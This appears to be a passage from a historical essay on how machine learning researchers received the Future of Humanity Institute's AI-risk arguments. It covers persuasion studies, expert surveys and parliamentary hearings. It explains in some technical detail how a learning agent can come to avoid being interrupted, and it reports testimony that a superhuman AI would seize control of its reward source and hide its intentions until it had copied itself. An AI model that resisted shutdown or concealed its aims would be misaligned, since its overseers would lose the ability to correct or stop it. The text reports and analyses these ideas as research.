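There is firmer evidence that prominent researchers were willing to appear alongside Bostrom. PhilEvents' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists him with LeCun and Russell among the speakers at a New York University conference that October. A few months later, Bostrom, Bengio, Russell and LeCun gave talks at a meeting on beneficial AI, according to *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). LeCun's presence shows that a researcher could reject Bostrom's conclusions and still think him worth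 debating. However, philosophers organised the first event and the Future of Life Institute the second. Neither was a machine learning conference, so Bostrom needed no approval from machine learning reviewers to take part.

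## Studies of which messengers and texts persuade machine learning researchers

A few studies have shown ordinary conference authors arguments about AI risk and asked what they thought, which the published reviews of *Superintelligence* did not do. Machine learning researchers seem to prefer technical writing from their own field to philosophy. It is much less clear whether a philosopher's name also puts them off.

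### Eight introductions to AI safety

In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study. About 28 researchers, from a random selection of 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR authors, read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns summarised the scores as rough rankings, with ties.

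| Introduction | Author's background | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (blog posts) | Machine learning professor | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Neuroscience | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with AI safety | Language-processing professor | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | 3rd |
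| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Machine learning researcher at OpenAI | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | AI professor | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Machine learning and alignment researcher | Joint 6th | Not ranked | Joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Analyst at a philanthropic foundation | Joint 6th | Joint 6th | Joint 4th |
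| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Philosopher | 8th | Joint 6th | 8th |

Carlsmith, the only philosopher, came last or joint last on every measure. Participants saw 37 minutes of a talk, not the long report it was based on, so the report's length can't be the reason. In their comments, some participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. The request to hear from AI researchers is the most direct sign that the author's identity mattered, but Gates and Burns did not report how many people made that request.

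Two of the rankings don't fit a simple preference for insiders. Gates's talk came second, although Gates is not an AI researcher (Stanford's *Vael Gates* lists a Berkeley doctorate in neuroscience). The talk was about what machine learning researchers had said in interviews, so the audience was hearing colleagues' opinions from an outsider. Christiano helped to pioneer the training of AI on human feedback and had technical credentials among the strongest on the list, but participants liked Christiano's talk no more than Cotra's essay.

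Each author wrote only one of the texts, so author, style, length and content all changed together. Steinhardt is a machine learning professor, but the chosen posts also say little about catastrophe and mostly argue that AI systems behave differently as they grow, a far less controversial claim. Cotra and Carlsmith argued most directly for existential risk, and participants agreed with them least. A reader who doubted that AI could end humanity might have ranked the texts in much the same way without having heard of any of the authors.

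The study also had smaller problems. Participants all read the material in a set order, so an early text may have influenced reactions to a later one. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, and Gates had not yet paid the participants, but Gates thought this made little difference because they criticised the material freely. Participants were not asked whether a text had changed their minds, so the one they liked most may not have persuaded any of them.

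A reader on LessWrong suggested rerunning the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates and Burns's side accepted that status was probably important, but doubted that they would have the time, money or access to researchers to test it.

### What happened in conversation

Gates had already interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Ninety-two came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and five came through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes 11 of the interviews as paid Zoom calls of 40 to 60 minutes.

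Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off, which is a plainer statement of part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 55 called the second valid. But 58 also called the first invalid at some point, which means many people were thinking aloud or changing their minds.

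They usually raised engineering objections, saying that designers would choose a better goal for the system, test it before release, or keep it under supervision. None of the common objections concerned who had first made the argument, which is mild evidence against the idea that researchers reject it because it came from philosophers. However, Gates did not ask about this and presented the arguments without Bostrom's name.

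Five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97, and 82 replied. Forty-two, or 51%, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive for a single conversation with an outsider, but there was no comparison group, and Gates did not ask in which direction beliefs had moved. People who had accepted the first argument were less likely than the rest to report a lasting effect. None of the 13 who had said in the interview that they might be interested in working on AI alignment later reported doing something new at work.

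The interviewees were also unusually willing to talk. Gates had introduced the project as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow's study of how active AI researchers saw their field, without mentioning AI safety. Few people replied. Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people, and the interviews provide no evidence about the many who ignored the email. An outsider with a respectable university affiliation and a neutral subject line can evidently get an hour with some machine learning researchers.

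Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen, based *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) on 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students in the field. The conversations included brief chats beside a poster and invited talks. He kept no systematic record of responses, so his account is closer to a practitioner's advice than to a survey.

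He found that people took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk. They became interested when he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does, and many of these conversations still reached existential risk half an hour later. Academics tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even those no journal had reviewed. They often agreed that the problem was real but rarely changed what they worked on, because they needed publications and doubted that work on AI safety would lead to them.

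Hobbhahn also reports that arguments as detailed as Cotra's usually worked well, whereas Cotra's essay did poorly with Gates and Burns's readers. The argument may be more persuasive when a fellow machine learning researcher makes it, when the listener can interrupt with questions, or when extinction comes up late, but his account can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether senior researchers are harder to convince. Hobbhahn found professors and postdocs the most dismissive, but he had spoken to only a handful and was junior to all of them. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* similarly found more sympathy among researchers with five years' experience or less. But among Gates's interviewees, those who accepted both arguments had published more highly cited work than those who did not.

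In a later comment, Hobbhahn wrote that he had since been talking more to lawmakers, journalists and civil society, and that people seemed much more receptive. He found that the thought of building something smarter than ourselves without knowing how to control it was "quite intuitively scary". This is one of the few cases of the same person taking the same concern to both of FHI's audiences. But ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so machine learning researchers might have been more receptive by then too.

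### Did the sceptics know the argument?

Some researchers may disagree with a philosopher because they have never encountered the argument, not because they distrust it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation by asking 111 people with machine learning training how well they knew certain terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about one in ten took part. Two thirds of the participants were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey.

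Sixty-three per cent of Field's respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Field's abstract says 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is one of the two main premises of *Superintelligence*, so a decade after the book came out, most respondents could not have had a considered opinion of that premise under that name. Only 33% were unfamiliar with the "alignment problem".

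However, vocabulary is a crude test. Forty-three per cent of respondents were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in machine learning theory. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly the idea behind instrumental convergence.

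People who knew the safety terms were somewhat less sceptical. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The overall relationship was weak, though Field calls it strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in opinion. The ten or so safety researchers could account for much of the correlation, since they knew the terms and were the most worried.

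It is also unclear whether reading the literature makes people worry or worried people read the literature. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports a similarly modest pattern in Gates's interviews, where people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were weakly more likely to sympathise with the arguments. Thirty of the interviewees who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment, so not having read the literature does not by itself make someone a sceptic.

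Unlike Gates and Burns, Field assigned readings at random. Each participant read one of four short passages: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that served as a baseline. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's passage the most plausible, but no passage had a statistically significant effect on opinion. Several participants objected to extrapolation from a graph, and one objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

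Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers and Field could have detected only a very large effect. The passages again differed in content as well as author, and none was by a philosopher. Still, if a short text by the co-author of the field's standard textbook barely moved these readers, using a technical messenger probably doesn't make them much easier to persuade.

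People new to the subject of AI risk may be easier to persuade in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk in which Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts on the arguments, none raised it and two lowered it. This is at most weak evidence, because the audience chose to attend and few were likely to be machine learning researchers.

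Unfamiliarity and distrust can also reinforce each other. A busy researcher who expects little from philosophers won't read them, and will then say in a survey that they have never heard of instrumental convergence. We can't tell from the answers to Field's questions whether a researcher avoided the subject for this reason or simply never came across it.

### Whom researchers trust

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 17% of those they contacted in autumn 2019. Several of the survey's authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked at FHI's governance centre. Respondents imagined that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI and rated how far they trusted each to act in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

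Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, at just over 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments scored lower, and militaries lower still. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. The American public had almost the opposite preferences. It gave the US military 1.56 and the UN 1.06.

Given these numbers, an appearance at the UN is less likely to damage someone's standing with researchers merely by association. An invitation from a national government might do less good, or some harm. But Zhang and colleagues asked who should have power over AI, not whose arguments are worth reading. Someone can trust the EU to regulate fairly and still think it knows little about neural networks. The survey had no questions about philosophers or FHI, and it predates the government AI safety institutes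 that now test models themselves.

### What a name does to the same text

Studies of peer review isolate the messenger's effect better, because researchers can show different people the same manuscript. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper with a Nobel laureate's name on it, a little-known researcher's name, or no name. Twenty-three per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting the laureate's version, 48% the anonymous version and 65% the little-known researcher's. More people also agreed to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name.

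Authors' names also influence machine learning reviewers, though perhaps less dramatically. ICLR began hiding the names in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) examined the effect using records of 5,027 submissions. Scores fell for the third of papers whose authors had the most citations and did not change significantly for the rest. The effect on which papers were accepted was negligible, because most of the affected papers were good enough to get in anyway. The paper also describes an experiment at another computer science conference, in which reviewers who could see the names gave papers from famous authors and prestigious institutions higher scores than the same papers received from reviewers who could not.

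At ICLR, well-known authors had an advantage, but obscure ones had no clear disadvantage. If researchers read essays on AI risk as ICLR reviewers read papers, a philosopher might simply lack the benefit of the doubt given to someone like Hinton or Russell. In Huber and colleagues' study, however, the paper did worse under an unknown author's name than with no author named.

Among the general public, the messenger seems to matter much less. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 American adults messages about AI's effect on the environment, randomly attributed to a scientist or a journalist. Whether the message was positive or negative had a large effect on opinions. The source affected only one of many outcomes, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

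*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a similar test, using public policy messages labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. More than 1,500 Americans took part, according to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (2026). Most believed the label, and the messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points whichever label they carried. However, the researchers designed each message to cite two expert sources and quote another expert, so even the messages labeled as AI-written had some human authority behind them.

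Machine learning researchers reading a speculative essay are probably more like the reviewers than like the public. They read to judge quality, they know who the prominent people in their field are, and an author's reputation gives them some information when the text contains no experiment to check. This is a guess that only an experiment on machine learning researchers could test.

### An experiment that would isolate the messenger

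No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have given machine learning researchers the same text on AI risk under different authors' names. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. A philosopher, a machine learning professor and a government AI institute could write a short essay together, and researchers would be randomly assigned a version naming only the philosopher, only the professor, only the institute, or no author. No attribution would be false, because all three would have written the essay, but the organisers would have to tell participants afterwards which authors they had left out.

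If the professor's version did better than the philosopher's, the professor's name could have helped or the philosopher's could have hurt. Only a comparison with the anonymous version would show which.

The invitation should not mention AI safety, as Gates's did not, so that it doesn't attract mainly people who already care about it. Participants would estimate the risk before and after reading the essay. They would also judge whether the argument was sound, and say at the end who they thought had written it and how much of the literature they already knew. The organisers should record how many people open the essay after seeing the author's name, since a philosopher's name may put most of them off.

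The sample would have to be much larger than in the existing studies. Suppose that a share p₁ of one group finds the argument sound and a share p₂ of another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. A gap as wide as the one between Huber and colleagues' laureate and their unknown author, 23% against 65%, would need only about 18 per group. A more modest gap, such as 50% against 35%, would need about 167, or 668 across the four groups. At the response rate Zhang and colleagues achieved, that means writing to about 3,900 researchers, and at Field's, nearly 6,700.

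Doubling the sample would allow a second version of the essay that reached the same conclusion using experiments on current models instead of thought experiments. If researchers preferred the technical version regardless of who signed it, FHI's difficulty was mainly its way of arguing, which its philosophers could have changed while remaining philosophers. Neither version would show what researchers think of Bostrom in particular, because they now associate his name with a bestseller, years of argument about it and the 1996 email.

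## The institute's technical papers, surveys and members trained in machine learning

FHI's members wrote conference papers partly to answer sceptical AI practitioners, and according to Sandberg these papers helped make technical safety research credible. FHI's researchers also received $1.8 million for the work in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants.

The institute's researchers studied several ways to control a powerful AI system, such as confining it to answering questions, making it indifferent to certain facts about the world, or having it infer what people want by watching them. Much of the early work was conceptual, but a 2016 paper about an off switch was much closer to what machine learning reviewers look for.

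### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, addresses a practical problem in reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for the outdoor job falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. A more capable agent might learn to disable the switch.

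Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the agent the right reward. They therefore set aside the problem of choosing a goal, which is central to *Superintelligence*, and asked only how to stop interruptions from distorting what the agent learns.

They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the agent switches from its usual policy (its rule for choosing actions) to a substitute, such as standing still. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

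θ · I(h) · π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a|h)

Here π is the usual policy and π_INT is the substitute. I(h) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stopped at the same spot would never learn what lies beyond it.

They call a policy safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 while the policy still becomes, in the long run, as good as the best policy for an uninterrupted agent. This must hold for any pattern of interruptions and any substitute policy. The agent then acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek the button.

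A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. One action gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a place where people can interrupt the agent, and an interrupted step there gives no reward. Another action gives 0.9 per step and keeps the agent out of reach. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 2 in total without interruptions, and the second is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account will then keep choosing the second action indefinitely, accepting a smaller reward per step to avoid being interrupted.

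Whether a standard learning algorithm ends up doing this depends on how it updates its estimates. Two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the *best* next action;
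- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent *actually takes*.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. The Q-learning target assumes that the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does, so a forced stop doesn't change the target. Sarsa's target includes the forced actions, so Sarsa learns to rate states where people tend to interrupt the agent as bad. They fixed Sarsa with one change, which was to calculate the target from an action drawn from the agent's usual policy, even when an interruption has forced a different one.

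Those proofs cover finite environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong also considered an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this agent satisfied a weaker version of their definition, which requires good performance only on average over time. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down, citing Bostrom's book and one other work for that worry.

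FHI's best-known technical paper therefore qualifies its director's argument. It shows that a very capable learner need not resist interruption, but not that the systems companies build will have this property. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether they could extend the result to policy-search methods, some of which developers later used to train language models on human feedback. Interruptions also become reliable only slowly. For the idealised agent, they set θ, the probability that pressing the button works, to 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps, so the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. They left open whether θ could rise faster, and how to handle planned interruptions that a useful agent ought to prepare for, such as a nightly one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m.

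Armstrong had already suggested giving an agent compensation to cancel out the effect of an interruption. Working with Orseau gave him a precise definition and a set of proofs, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted their paper in 2016. The published version lists his email address at Oxford's philosophy faculty. Armstrong had worked on the problem for years, and the collaboration gave DeepMind an early result on a question that anyone nervous about AI was likely to ask.

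Both sides seemed pleased with the collaboration. The University of Oxford quotes the DeepMind author as calling it "a real pleasure to work with Stuart" and predicting further work with FHI, though the quote comes from an FHI press release. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) calls the result "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction. Armstrong was also affiliated with MIRI, so this praise isn't independent either.

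Owain Evans and colleagues worked on the related problem of preventing accidents while an agent is still learning. In two papers from 2017, they studied human oversight of reinforcement learning, in which a person watches the agent and steps in before it does something disastrous. Because a person can't watch indefinitely, one approach is to train a second program to imitate the overseer's decisions. Researchers could test this on existing systems without having any opinion about superintelligence.

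### What Müller and Bostrom asked

FHI's philosophers could also use surveys to reach a sceptical audience, by quoting researchers' opinions instead of their own. Sandberg says that FHI pioneered systematic surveys of experts about AI's future, though researchers had been polled on the subject before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions that the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

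Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a system existed, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. They also asked how likely machines were to go on to greatly surpass every human in most professions, and how good or bad the overall effect on humanity would be.

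| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
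| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The combined response rate was 31%, and the average probability given to existential catastrophe was 18%. People who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted raised that average, because they sent about two thirds of the replies and were by far the most worried. Still, the most-cited authors gave a further 13% to outcomes that were bad on balance, for a total of about one chance in five of some kind of bad result.

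Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire under their own names and assumed that most people in the Greek and most-cited groups "would not know us, or even of us". In 2013, then, FHI's director expected to be unknown to most of the leading figures in AI. The groups also differed on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software. FHI had published a roadmap for it, and 46% of respondents from the general intelligence conferences thought such work might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, but none of the most-cited authors did.

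### Etzioni's counter-poll

By 2016 Bostrom was well known enough for Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, to run a survey challenging him. Etzioni presented it in *MIT Technology Review*, where he complained that Bostrom relied on surveys for his evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI, the field's main scientific society, sent the survey to 193 of its fellows that March, and 80 replied (41%).

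In his survey, Etzioni asked the fellows one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

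Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and Etzioni had counted him as unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same reasoning people could ignore climate change, and that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

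They were right about what the poll could show, and its results hardly conflict with the earlier survey. The most-cited authors had given even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and even odds of superintelligence within 30 years after that, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well. But the evidence that leading researchers saw a threat was thin, because "more than half" of 29 people may be as few as 15. Etzioni had the larger sample of eminent researchers, but he asked them about timing. Bostrom's argument did not depend on that, and *Superintelligence* explicitly makes no claim that a breakthrough is close.

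Etzioni had also named Bostrom in the question, so fellows who disliked the book may have answered partly with its author in mind, though nobody tested this. Etzioni's article quoted an unnamed fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for including it. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work but still disagreed with them on many details. Dafoe had not yet joined FHI, so Bostrom's critics were hearing the defence from people outside the institute, including Russell, a leading AI researcher.

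### Surveys of ordinary conference authors

Katja Grace, working with Evans, Dafoe and two others, ran a much better survey in 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. The researchers had no particular connection with FHI. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction.

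Wording affected the answers here too. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same question, and the typical answer was 122 years. They also presented an argument for AI risk in Russell's words, not Bostrom's, and 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. They did not test a version attributed to a philosopher, so it is unclear how much Russell's reputation contributed to that agreement.

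A group that included Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023, with 2,778 from six leading conferences and journals. In 2023 the typical respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of those contacted took part, and individual experts disagree widely. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. Even so, the claim that only philosophers take the risk seriously is no longer plausible.

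### Osborne and Cohen before MPs

Sandberg names eight FHI staff who presented to the British parliament. Two of them, Maike Osborne (listed in the transcripts as Michael Osborne) and Michael Cohen, had the technical training that Bostrom lacked. Osborne is a professor of machine learning at Oxford. *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023) lists Osborne's specialities as Bayesian optimisation and probabilistic numerics, which are both mathematical methods. Cohen was a doctoral student in engineering science. The committee listed neither under FHI, so the MPs would have seen them as Oxford engineers.

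Osborne first appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 28 June 2016, five weeks after Owen Cotton-Barratt had given evidence to the same inquiry. The chair asked both how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt cited surveys, while Osborne called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect" and said that recent progress came mostly from applying existing methods to narrow tasks with plenty of data (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Progress since then has made his forecast look far too cautious.

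Much of the session was about jobs. Osborne expected new occupations to replace those that machines took over, but feared the new ones would pay less. The MP Tania Mathias then raised what she called "the Hollywood question", asking how anyone could check that a learning system was still working as intended. Osborne replied that this was a critical question for machine learning, and criticised deep learning because its results were hard to verify. Asked whether AI could be aligned with human values, Osborne said the difficulty was knowing what those values were, since the field had advanced by choosing problems with clear right answers. Osborne therefore shared FHI's worry about control, but not its sense of urgency.

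Osborne was much more alarmed on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when he and Cohen were the first witnesses as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI governance. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Cohen told MPs that superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He compared training an AI to training an animal with treats. A dog does what its owner wants because it can't reach the treats by itself, but a bear would probably take them by force. He said an AI trained to seek rewards would likewise take control of their source if it could, then put as much energy as possible into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

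Neither Bostrom nor Cotton-Barratt had described anything so stark to a select committee. Cohen's version draws on the same idea as instrumental convergence, since controlling the source of the reward is useful whatever the reward was for, but he tied it to how engineers train existing systems. He wanted rules for agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and thought that systems that only predict, or that imitate people, could remain largely unregulated. Regulators would examine the algorithm's design, so they would not need to understand the inner workings of the trained system.

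Cohen faced the usual objections despite his technical background. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen said that a system much smarter than people would hide its intentions until it had copied itself elsewhere, and Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic. Aaron Bell was reminded of fears that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at both dangers and found only the one from AI credible. Asked when such a system might arrive, he thought there was a small chance of one within five years and some chance that none would arrive for another 60.

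Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said about regulating opaque systems, called the bleak scenario realistic, and compared the danger to the one people posed to the dodo. Osborne also warned of an arms race between companies, citing reports that Google would accept more risk to compete with OpenAI. This was a large change from 2016, when Osborne had called general AI distant. Osborne had already worked with Bostrom's programme at the Oxford Martin School for years by then, so exposure to the philosophers' argument was evidently not enough to cause the change. The progress of language models is a more likely reason, since Osborne stressed at the hearing how far they had exceeded expectations.

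Other researchers seem to have published little about the hearing itself, but some may have been sympathetic to Cohen's proposal. Yoshua Bengio and Russell were among his co-authors when he made a similar case for regulating long-term planning agents in *Science* in 2024. By then the mood had changed for other reasons. Four months after the hearing, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

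### Who got the recognition

The technical authors published in stronger venues. Müller and Bostrom's survey appeared in a book that Müller edited, while Grace's team published theirs in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and Orseau and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents* at a machine learning conference. Oxford's philosophers also saw the value of that paper and included it among the six pieces of research they submitted to support their claims about FHI's impact.

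Citations are harder to interpret, because researchers cite a book for many reasons. Orseau and Armstrong cited *Superintelligence* to offer a counterexample, and Etzioni used its definition to argue against the book. These citations show that Bostrom's ideas had become a reference point within three years of his assuming that leading researchers had never heard of him, but they don't show that researchers agreed with him. A citation to a method or a benchmark more often means that someone found it useful, and Evans earned this kind of standing with his test of truthfulness.

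Companies did deal with the philosophers directly. Bostrom gave a talk at DeepMind in September 2014, soon after his book came out. People at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, helped write FHI's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Oxford also claims credit for a 2020 report on how developers can let outsiders check their safety promises. OpenAI said it would adopt several of that report's recommendations. Oxford says Miles Brundage led FHI's contributors, but its own staff table shows that he left in August 2018. FHI's people did contribute to the report, but Brundage had already moved to OpenAI.

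The clearest exception to the pattern is a 2023 paper on whether AI systems could be conscious, led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. It assessed existing systems against theories from neuroscience. Bengio was a co-author, so he was evidently willing to work with philosophers on a question that needed them. The paper also gave computer scientists a list of specific features and let them check whether a given system has each one.

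The later jobs of FHI's researchers suggest that they had technical skills, but are weak evidence that AI laboratories admired the institute. Jan Leike, who came to FHI with a doctorate in reinforcement learning, went on to DeepMind and then led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Evans founded a research group, Truthful AI, and Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI. Employers probably hired people like Leike for abilities they had before they joined FHI, though the institute may have influenced what they chose to work on.

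## Whether influence on policy changed researchers' opinion

Invitations from Parliament and the UN could have made FHI's philosophers look more respectable to machine learning researchers, since people expect serious institutions to consult credible experts. They could instead have caused resentment, because the philosophers were advising governments on a technology that other people built. Or researchers who didn't read committee transcripts could have barely noticed the invitations.

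If official attention had made Bostrom more respectable to researchers, some would have cited a hearing or a UN talk as a reason for reading him or inviting him to speak. If it had caused resentment, there would have been complaints about particular appearances, probably from people who thought the politicians should have called them instead. Indifference is harder to detect because indifferent researchers would have said nothing, but so might others. A researcher who thought better of Bostrom after the UN talk, for example, had little reason to say so in print. Average opinion could also have stayed the same while individual opinions moved in opposite directions.

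No known survey measured similar researchers' opinions of FHI before and after a prominent appearance, which could have tested whether its policy influence changed those opinions. Katja Grace's surveys of conference authors covered AI and its dangers, not the people who had warned of them, and Zhang and colleagues' survey on trust did not mention FHI. The remaining evidence is what individual researchers said and the order of events.

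### Few known reactions before 2023

The clearest known reaction from those years is Joanna Bryson's complaint about the 2018 Westminster meeting. She objected to what Bostrom said there about AlphaGo and AI safety, not to his presence. The same remarks might have annoyed her just as much at a computer science conference, though MPs and peers were less likely than computer scientists to notice the errors she saw.

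Other researchers who could have objected to the institute's influence on policy mostly complained about other things. Michael Wooldridge, who testified alongside Bostrom in 2017, wrote afterwards about unfair press coverage. Oren Etzioni ran his poll five months after Bostrom appeared at UN headquarters, but his stated complaint was about Bostrom's use of surveys. This fits indifference better than resentment, though three people are far too few to represent a field.

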